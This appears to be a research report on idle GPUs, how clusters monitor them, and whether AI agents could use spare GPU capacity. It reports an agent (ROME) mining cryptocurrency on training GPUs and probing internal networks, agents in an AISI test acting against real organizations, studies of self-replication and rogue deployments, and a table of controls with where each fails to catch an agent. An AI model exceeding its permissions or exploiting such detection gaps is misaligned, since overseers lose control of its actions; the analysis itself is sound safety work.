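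A department that is billed internally for GPUs will probably notice if its bill doubles. But if it pays for what its jobs request, as at Alibaba, it can't tell from the bill that a GPU has gone idle, because the amount stays the same.

### Reasons for doubt

Measuring a GPU's activity takes more work than measuring a CPU's. All common operating systems report how busy the CPUs are without extra software. To measure how much of a GPU is in use, an operator has to install a tool such as DCGM. The survey by Weakley and colleagues found that few scientific clusters had done so. Many operators therefore know which job holds a GPU but not whether the job is using it.

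Heavy use also stands out less on a GPU cluster. If a server for a company's internal web pages suddenly runs at full load all night, someone may suspect a fault or an intruder. On a cluster for training models, operators want full load all night. It won't trigger an alert for idle GPUs, and an alert for busy GPUs would go off constantly.

Where companies hoard GPUs, the people responsible may know that a GPU is idle and choose to keep it anyway. In that case, the first three steps have succeeded. From outside, that GPU looks the same as one that everyone has forgotten.

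In the clusters of Cast AI's customers, average utilization was 5 percent for GPUs and 8 percent for CPUs, although GPUs cost much more. This shows that a high price alone doesn't keep hardware busy. It is only weak evidence against the claim that GPUs are watched more closely, because companies may watch their GPUs carefully and still hold on to idle ones for fear of a shortage.

### What users look at

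Kaczmarski, Narębski and Przymus (2026), in *Underutilization in Research GPU Clusters*, asked users of Warsaw University of Technology's Eden cluster how often they check their GPUs. The researchers first went through the cluster's logs and found several users whose long-running jobs repeatedly stayed below 40 percent utilization. Interviews with two of these users helped the researchers write a 41-item questionnaire, which they sent to 50 active users in the fall of 2025. They received 33 valid responses.

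| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Often monitor GPU utilization | 29% |
| Rarely or never monitor it | 47% |
| Would adjust their settings if someone detected inefficiency | 88% |
| Consider dashboards useful | 76% |
| Value training materials | 82% |

The first two percentages don't match whole numbers of people out of 33, so some respondents may have skipped the question, or the paper may contain a small error. If nearly everyone answered, about ten people often monitored their GPUs and about 15 rarely or never did.

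The survey is small, but it covers a large part of the cluster's active users. The true share among all 50 could be anywhere from about 19 percent, if none of the 17 people who didn't respond often monitored their GPUs, to about 53 percent, if all of them did. People who care about efficiency were probably more likely to fill in a long questionnaire about it, so the true share may well be below 29 percent.

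Many of the users assumed, probably wrongly, that the scheduler handles efficiency, or had no convenient way to see readings during a long run. Kaczmarski and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which users measured how long their jobs took, because they were billed for processing time, but didn't consider that GPU utilization could be improved.

These answers are about users, and an administrator might watch a GPU that its user ignores. In Warsaw, the researchers could use existing logs to connect low utilization to particular people once they looked. But according to the paper, the inefficiency had gone unnoticed until then. Probably nobody had been checking the logs regularly.

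A survey of operators would be stronger evidence than a survey of users. It could ask which readings operators collect, who looks at them, and how long an unused GPU typically goes unnoticed. It would also have to ask the same questions about CPU servers to show whether operators watch GPUs more closely.

### A cluster without activity readings

Some large clusters did not collect detailed GPU readings a few years ago. In *Horizontally Fused Training Array*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied the cluster of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Canada, between July and September 2020. The cluster served 501 researchers and had 720 GPUs, with 240 more coming online in the last few days of the study. The team could analyze the logs of 51,338 jobs, but the cluster did not actively monitor the GPUs' performance counters, the hardware readings behind figures such as SM activity.

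The researchers had to collect readings by hand to find out how busy the GPUs were. They did this for 13 randomly chosen jobs, and none had an SM activity above 24 percent.

All 13 came from one category, single-GPU jobs that a user submits in batches with small variations, for example to find out which settings train a model best. Jobs of this kind took 46 percent of the GPU-hours, so low use among them matters for the whole cluster, although 13 jobs are too few for a reliable average. The researchers identified these jobs partly by checking whether a user had submitted several within 60 seconds under nearly identical names, which meant that a script was submitting them. Someone who starts dozens of jobs this way is unlikely to check the GPU behind each one.

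The Vector Institute could easily find out whose jobs these were. Wang and colleagues interviewed 11 of the most active users, and seven said that more than half of their jobs were of this type. But the institute's cluster had no readings, and few people looked at the readings from the Warsaw cluster. The Vector Institute's cluster may have changed since 2020.

### Rules that single out GPUs

The best evidence that some operators watch GPUs more closely is that Princeton, Virginia, Florida and Northeastern automatically end jobs that leave their GPUs idle. Their rules don't apply to a job that leaves 32 reserved CPU cores idle, though a university may deal with it in some other way. Programming these rules, answering complaints from users and handling exceptions all take staff time, so these universities must consider idle GPUs a bigger problem than idle CPU cores.

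NVIDIA went further on its own research clusters, where engineers contacted the teams that wasted the most. By contrast, Alibaba's main response to idle CPU cores on ASI is to run other programs on them.

However, operators who publish a policy or an article about idle GPUs are probably more attentive than most, because a university that ignores the problem has nothing to publish about it.

### Why the figures for ordinary servers don't help

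In the best-known estimate for ordinary servers, Jonathan Koomey and Jon Taylor reported in 2015 that about 30 percent of the 4,000 servers in their sample were "comatose", meaning they had done no useful work for at least six months. This figure can't be compared with average GPU utilization, because it counts only machines that do nothing, and a fleet can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

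| Hypothetical fleet of 100 machines | Idle for six months | Average utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 30 do nothing, 70 are busy half the time | 30% | 35% |
| All 100 are busy 5% of the time | 0% | 5% |

The second fleet has no comatose machines, but it wastes far more capacity.

A fair comparison with ordinary servers would need the share of GPUs that had done nothing for six months. On many research clusters, time limits on jobs would keep that share close to zero even if nobody watched the GPUs. A comparison using rented cloud GPUs, which have no such limit, would be more informative.

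### Unauthorized use as a test

How long a stranger's program runs on a GPU is a better measure of how closely people are watching than whether the GPU is idle. An owner may know that a GPU is idle and not mind, but hardly any owner would tolerate a stranger's program on it. Someone who notices the program and understands what it is will normally stop it.

Most documented cases involve cryptocurrency mining, in which a computer earns digital money by repeating a calculation an enormous number of times. A miner who uses someone else's hardware keeps the money, while the owner pays for the machines and electricity.

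In one early case, a contractor used supercomputers at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, to mine cryptocurrency. He had been hired in January 2018 for data archiving and software support. CSIRO detected a "serious impairment" of its systems and told the police, who searched his home in March (Australian Federal Police, *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers*, 2020).

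According to iTnews' *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer*, the mining lasted just over a month and affected two high-performance computers, which the Australian navy and a heart research institute also used. It earned the contractor about A$9,400 and cost CSIRO almost A$77,000 in lost capacity. Neither account specifies whether the mining ran on GPUs. It may have, because one of the two currencies was Ether, which people then mined mainly on GPUs.

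The effect on the system's performance seems to have raised the alarm at CSIRO. Many people depend on a busy shared machine and may notice when it slows down. That supports the argument about rival users, but it applies to any busy supercomputer, with or without GPUs.

### Mining in the cloud

Cloud providers measure every machine they rent out, because they bill for it. Even so, unauthorized mining in the cloud has gone on for months.

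The U.S. Department of Justice's *Minnesota Man Pleads Guilty in “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (2025) describes a man who used his former employer's Amazon cloud account to mine Ether between December 2020 and May 2021. He had resigned from the e-commerce company in February 2020. He sold the Ether for just over $7,000, but the mining cost the company more than $45,000. If the mining lasted six months, that was about $7,500 a month, roughly the price of renting three A100s today. The department doesn't identify the hardware or explain how the company found out.

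In a much larger case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024) alleged that a man took more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two well-known cloud providers between January and August 2021. The department gave the same figures when it later announced his sentence, and put the value of the mined currency at nearly $1 million. The computing was worth about $440,000 a month, enough to rent 150 to 200 A100s at today's prices, though the indictment doesn't mention GPUs.

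The providers asked the man about questionable data usage and unpaid bills, but he deflected their questions. They knew which accounts to ask about, but the accounts were under various personal and company names, which made it harder to see who was behind them. The usage was recorded and someone reviewed it, but the mining continued for months because the providers either accepted his answers or didn't act on their doubts.

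In these three cases, the owners lost about 3.5 to 8 times as much as the miners earned. The high costs gave the owners a good reason to look for mining, but didn't guarantee that the mining would end quickly.

US prosecutors have also accused two Canadians of hacking into universities and other educational institutions that had supercomputers. Greig (2026), in *Canadian extradited to US for allegedly hacking schools*, reports that the campaign allegedly ran from June 2016 to December 2019 and involved at most ten computers at a time. Some of the computers may have mined for only a few days of that period. The news report doesn't mention GPUs, and the ten computers were not necessarily supercomputers.

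### Mining on clusters of A100s

In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz discovered the clearest case of outsiders mining on AI hardware. The attackers broke into clusters running Ray, an open-source program for spreading AI work across many machines, and looked particularly for those with NVIDIA GPUs. On one cluster of A100s, a mining program used almost 24 GB of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed 0 percent GPU utilization.

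An administrator relying on that dashboard would have concluded that the GPUs were idle. A second, independent measurement, such as power draw or memory use, could have revealed the contradiction.

The attackers may have been active since September 2024, about 14 months before Oligo found them. Renting a single A100 for that whole time would have cost between $31,000 and $41,000. But Lumelsky and Elbaz don't report how long any one GPU was affected, and some owners may have found and removed the mining program within days.

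Other criminals sometimes noticed the mining before the owners stopped it, so they were evidently checking what ran on the machines more often than some owners were. Several groups were competing for the same machines, and they shut down each other's mining programs as well as legitimate work.

Oligo's report counts more than 200,000 Ray servers that anyone could reach over the internet. Only some of these were vulnerable or already compromised, and others were traps set by security researchers. The report also doesn't give the number with GPUs, so its count can't be used as the number of hijacked GPU clusters. Oligo sells security software, so it benefits when people worry about such attacks.

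The operators of these clusters had also ignored the developers' advice to run Ray only in a closed network. The clusters are probably among the least carefully managed, so a case like this is weak evidence of how closely a large AI company watches its GPUs.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

In the most unusual case, an AI agent started mining cryptocurrency without any person deciding that it should. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the development of the agent, ROME, which writes and runs computer programs. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes the research team as affiliated with Alibaba. Part of ROME's training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. ROME ran its programs in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from other systems.

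Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security violations from a research team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, and there were attempts to reach machines on the internal network. The researchers first treated this as an ordinary security incident and suspected a mistake in the network settings or a break-in from outside.

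But the violations kept returning at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team compared the times of the firewall's alerts with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent itself had started the actions. It had used some of the GPUs reserved for training to mine cryptocurrency, which none of its tasks had called for.

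*Let It Flow* calls the mining an "instrumental side effect" of training an agent that can use tools on its own. Axios wrote that the agent "went rogue and started a side hustle", which suggests more of a plan than the paper describes. The paper doesn't report how much GPU time the mining took, how much it earned, or how long it had run before the firewall's first alert.

A system recorded the traffic and people responded to the alert urgently, but finding out whose work it was took much longer. The scheduler's records presumably would not have helped, because the GPUs belonged to the team's own training job and the agent was part of that job. The mining could recur in later runs while the researchers were still looking for an outside intruder or a faulty setting.

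The firewall detected the mining from its network traffic, and it could have caught the same traffic from an ordinary server. The researchers mention that the first sign did not come from their training curves, the charts that show how well a model is learning, though they presumably checked these regularly as part of their job. A GPU utilization alert would probably have missed the mining too, because the GPUs were supposed to be busy.

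### What gave the mining away

| Case | Time the mining went on | What raised the alarm | Did it use GPUs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIRO, 2018 | Just over a month | Impaired performance | Not stated |
| Former employer's cloud account, 2020–2021 | Up to six months | Not stated | Not stated |
| Two cloud providers, 2021 | Up to eight months | Odd usage and unpaid bills prompted questions | Not stated |
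| US educational institutions, 2016–2019 (alleged) | Three and a half years for the whole campaign | Not stated | Not stated |
| Clusters running Ray, 2024–2025 | Possibly 14 months for the whole campaign | Research by an outside security company | Yes |
| ROME, paper from 2025 | Not stated | A firewall | Yes |

In the known cases, unauthorized work was discovered through slow machines, strange bills, an outside researcher or a firewall, all of which can also expose it on an ordinary server. GPU monitoring did not lead to the discovery in either of the two cases that definitely involved GPUs, and in one of them a dashboard was misleading. If organizations do watch GPUs more closely, these cases don't show that it helps them catch intruders. They may be watching mostly for wasted capacity, as with the rules that end idle jobs.

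The list can't show whether people find mining on GPUs sooner than mining on other hardware, because it has only six cases, four of the accounts don't identify the hardware, and the times measure different things.

The public also hears only about cases that someone detected. Intruders who were never caught are missing from the table, so the real detection times could be longer than it suggests. They could also be shorter, because if an administrator notices a strange program on a GPU and stops it within hours, the police and the press will probably never hear of it. Both kinds of missing cases could be common, and the known cases don't show which is more common.

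A drill would avoid this problem because the security team would know about every case, including those that nobody noticed. With management's approval, the team could run a harmless program on ten GPUs and ten ordinary servers, leave it off every team's list of approved work, and record how long it takes for anyone to ask about it. If people asked about most of the GPUs within a day and most of the servers after a month, or never, the claim would hold for that organization. The drill could also record why people asked late or not at all, for instance because nobody saw the readings or because someone saw them and assumed that the work was legitimate.

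## What do idle GPUs mean for AI agents that need them?

Idle GPUs probably make no difference to most AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out actions, such as running code or filling in a web form, without a person approving each one. The model needs GPUs, but many agents use a model that a company runs for them, so idle GPUs elsewhere don't affect them. Idle GPUs could matter to an agent that runs its own copy of a model, but most are inaccessible to it, reserved for someone else, or free only briefly.

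### Three kinds of agent

An API agent sends its requests over the internet to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A self-hosted agent runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on GPUs that its operator rents or owns. An unauthorized agent uses GPUs without permission from the people responsible for them.

| Agent | Whose GPUs run the model? | Who pays? | Who could notice it? |
|---|---|---|---|
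| API agent | The model company's | The account holder | The model company, or anyone who checks the bill |
| Self-hosted agent | The operator's own or rented GPUs | The operator | The cloud provider or cluster administrator, or anyone who checks the bill |
| Unauthorized agent | Someone else's | The owner or renter of the GPUs | The owner, a security team or the cloud provider |

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) examines how outsiders could detect AI systems that operate outside human control. It notes that an agent that uses a model through an API needs only a laptop, and all its requests go through the model company. The experts interviewed for the paper had the most confidence in monitoring this kind of traffic, because advanced models run at only a few cloud providers. But the companies that can see the traffic are not the organizations that currently look for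 such systems.

A forgotten API agent keeps costing its owner money until someone closes the account or a payment fails. It doesn't tie up a GPU, because the model company runs its requests on GPUs that also serve other customers.

A forgotten self-hosted agent ties up GPUs. Its operator may gradually stop paying attention, since Bollinger and colleagues found that people review an agent's work less critically once the agent proves useful, and lose track of what it has done. A cloud provider can see that a machine is running and paid for, but not whether the customer still wants the results. If the operator owns the machine, outsiders can see even less.

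Many people run models on their own machines. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports on a 293-day scan of the internet for publicly reachable computers running Ollama, a program for self-hosting models. The scan found 175,108 of these computers, of which 36 percent appeared only once. About 13 percent appeared more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76 percent of all observations.

SentinelLABS calls nearly a fifth of these computers anonymous because it could not classify the networks they were on. Their owners may still use them every day, for example to run a model at home. Some of the computers may not have a GPU, since Ollama also works without one.

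Hardware owners usually pay for unauthorized agents without knowing it. ROME, an agent that mined cryptocurrency on its developers' training GPUs, is a partial example because the developers had started it themselves and only the mining was unauthorized.

### How much memory a model needs

The number of GPUs that a self-hosted or unauthorized agent needs depends mainly on the size of its model. To run at normal speed, the model's parameters, also called weights, have to fit in GPU memory:

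Memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often publish weights at two bytes (16 bits) per parameter. Operators can compress them to one byte or half a byte, usually with some loss of quality.

| Model | Bytes per parameter | Memory for weights | Minimum number of 80 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 0.5 | 7 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion parameters | 1 | 70 GB | 1 |
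| 1 trillion parameters | 0.5 | 500 GB | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2.8 trillion parameters | 0.5 | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2.8 trillion parameters | 2 | 5,600 GB | 70 |

The GPUs also need working memory, mostly for the KV caches of current conversations. The 70-billion-parameter model leaves 10 GB for this on an 80 GB GPU. Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, takes up about 520 GB when compressed to half a byte per parameter, according to Local AI Master, a website about self-hosting. The site lists eight H100s or four B200s as suitable hardware. Eight H100s have 640 GB, so about 120 GB would remain for working memory.

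Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good example of what a capable self-hosted agent needs today. Moonshot AI, its Chinese developer, released the weights in November 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scores 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4 percent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, points out that being able to download the model doesn't mean being able to run it, and that one machine with consumer graphics cards has almost no chance of running it.

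The model card for the version it builds on, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion "activated" parameters, so the model uses less than 4 percent of its parameters for each token. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may need different parameters.

GPUs typically come in nodes of eight, so an operator who needs 18 would probably rent 24. At $3 to $4 an hour each, 24 A100s would cost about $53,000 to $70,000 a month. A company would probably notice a bill of that size, though it could easily overlook the cost of a single forgotten A100.

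Most self-hosted models are much smaller. On the computers that SentinelLABS found, models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common, closely followed by smaller ones, and 72 percent of the formats used about half a byte per parameter. At that size per parameter, a 14-billion-parameter model would need only about 7 GB.

### Why scattered GPUs suit only small models

A small model can run on any single GPU with enough free memory, but a large model needs many GPUs at the same time, and those GPUs have to exchange data for every token.

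Suppose an operator splits Kimi K3.1 Pro among 18 GPUs. Each token passes through the model's 93 layers, so each GPU would hold about five layers and pass its results to the next GPU. Within one cluster, each transfer takes far less than a millisecond. If the GPUs were in different cities and each transfer took 20 milliseconds, the transfers for one token would take 18 × 20 = 360 milliseconds. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, which is not unusual for an agent working on a hard problem, the transfers would take an hour.

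Idle GPUs could work on several answers at once, but that wouldn't make any one of them finish sooner. An agent often needs the result of one step before it can start the next, so it would still be slow with more GPUs.

Small models may be enough for some harmful purposes. *Small models, big threats* (2026) estimates that ten V100s would provide enough computing power for every AI-assisted threat campaign it considers, but acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that such small models are capable enough. If they are, idle GPUs in shared clusters matter less, because ten used V100s cost only thousands of dollars.

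### Could an agent use the GPUs that are idle?

Agents could run unnoticed on idle GPUs only if those GPUs were usable, reachable, free for long enough and unclaimed by anyone else.

Many idle GPUs are usable. On Alibaba's ASI cluster, more than 20,000 idle GPUs were located where a job needing eight GPUs and 128 CPUs could have run. Two nodes with eight H20s each have 1,536 GB of GPU memory, which is enough for the compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so fragmentation would not necessarily prevent even a very large model from running.

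Other GPUs may be idle for much of the day but have little free memory for an agent's model. The generative models that serve users on ASI typically leave less than 6 GB free on an H20, which is too little for even a compressed 14-billion-parameter model.

An agent can't reach most usable GPUs, because schedulers allocate them only to people with an account and, normally, a quota. ASI serves Alibaba's own departments, and the university clusters serve their own researchers. An agent that a researcher starts on such a cluster can use free GPUs within the researcher's quota, but it runs as an ordinary job under the researcher's name. ROME had access to GPUs because it was part of a training job that already held them, and it would have had the same access in a cluster with no free GPUs.

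Idle GPUs also tend not to stay free for long. The typical pause between requests to a model lasts seconds. Alibaba's teams lend out GPUs at night and take them back when traffic picks up. An agent that saves its progress could cope with these interruptions, as offline inference does, but it couldn't work continuously.

Interruptions are a bigger problem for large models that are split across many GPUs. If a model needs 18 GPUs, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of staying available for a day, the chance that all 18 stay available is 0.9¹⁸, or 15 percent. Losing any one would stop the model until the operator found a replacement and reloaded the missing part of the model.

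Someone has usually already claimed the idle GPUs. High- and low-priority jobs together held 93 percent of ASI's GPUs, so other users were already running work on much of the spare capacity. A company that hoards GPUs also knows it has them and may need them soon.

A forgotten cloud machine comes closest to meeting all four conditions. It may have whole GPUs free, nobody is waiting for it, and it keeps running as long as someone pays. But an outside agent has no right to use it and normally can't access it. No published record shows how many such machines exist.

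### What would reveal a working agent?

An alarm for idle GPUs is poorly suited to finding a working agent, because the agent makes its GPU busy. An agent that took over a forgotten GPU could even make the cluster's utilization figures look better.

Other controls work regardless of how busy the GPU is:

| Control | How it could end or expose an agent | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership check | An administrator asks who is responsible for the job and whether they still want it | Nobody asks, or the records name someone who has left |
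| Bill | The payer questions the cost, or the provider closes an unpaid account | The bill is small, or someone keeps paying it automatically |
| Quota | The agent uses up GPUs that the team needs for other jobs, so someone looks for the cause | The team has quota to spare |
| Preemption | The scheduler stops the agent to make room for more important work | The agent's job has high priority, or nobody else needs the GPU |
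| Time limit | The scheduler ends the job when its time is up | The machine or service has no limit |

None of these controls is certain to work quickly, since the unauthorized mining in the cloud went on for months. On a home machine, the electricity bill may be the only check on unauthorized use.

An abandoned agent can hold a GPU while doing almost no work. Suppose a team sets up an agent to answer questions about an internal product, and the company later drops the product. The model stays loaded, but only a few questions arrive each month. The GPU is execution-idle almost all the time, as it might be for a service that people still depend on. A rule against idle services could free the GPU, but only someone who knows about the product can say whether the agent should still exist.

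An unauthorized agent's network traffic may also reveal it, as ROME's did. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes another case, from July 2026, though the agents in it weren't trying to obtain GPUs. AISI was testing several models on a cybersecurity challenge when its security team noticed unusual data transfers. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent had taken unapproved action against real people and organizations on the internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

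### Could an agent pay for its own GPUs?

A forgotten agent normally stops when its operator stops paying. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider what would happen if an agent could earn enough to keep itself running. It would have to meet this condition:

Expected revenue ≥ cost of running the model + tools + cloud machines + transaction fees + failed attempts

Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Renting one A100 for a week costs $504 to $672, so the agent's income would have covered 30 to 40 percent of one GPU. The 24 A100s for Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost at least $12,000 a week. The agent could have afforded to run MiniMax M2.5, for which Qu and colleagues cite a reported cost of about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. That would have left about $32 for everything else.

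Agents' earning power has probably grown since then. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects in which an agent succeeded only 2.5 percent of the time. *Progress Report* (2026), from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, describes agents that complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress is easy to check. But agents would also need to find customers and make a profit, and in April 2026 Qu and colleagues saw little evidence that agents could support themselves for long.

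Idle GPUs would not help such an agent much, because it would rent its hardware on the open market, and the GPUs that companies hoard are not for rent. Hoarding also makes it harder for the agent, like any other customer, to find a GPU to rent.

Money would not protect the agent from being shut down either. Qu and colleagues point out that a provider can stop the agent by switching off the machine it runs on. To survive that, the agent would have to start copies elsewhere faster than people shut them down.

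### How close are agents to getting and keeping GPUs?

AISI tests some of the necessary skills with RepliBench, a set of simplified tasks that includes buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of the tasks, while two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time by summer 2025. Models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there.

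AISI thought at the time that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. AISI adds in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate itself or would try to. The results are more than a year old, and models have become much more capable since.

Researchers disagree about how much the existing experiments show. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on models released up to mid-2025. It rates the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it examined pointed in opposite directions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability that agents can replicate.

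*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey, describes a similar conflict. In one study, models created a working copy of themselves on the same machine. In another, they managed many of the steps but not the whole process, and had particular trouble with identity checks. Both results can be true, because a model that copies itself on its own machine already has suitable hardware, while one that has to move must first get a provider to accept it as a customer.

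*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) adds to the evidence that models have the technical skills to self-replicate. It reports that publicly available models did so in tests, although the most capable models may need far more hardware.

Agents inside AI companies can get GPUs much more easily, because they already work on the companies' systems. In February and March 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it very robust.

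According to METR's progress report, the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a priority. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

These conclusions assume that someone investigates, so they don't show how long a small deployment would last if nobody suspected anything. A company with hundreds of thousands of GPUs might not notice if one used eight of them. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and the companies have released stronger models since March.
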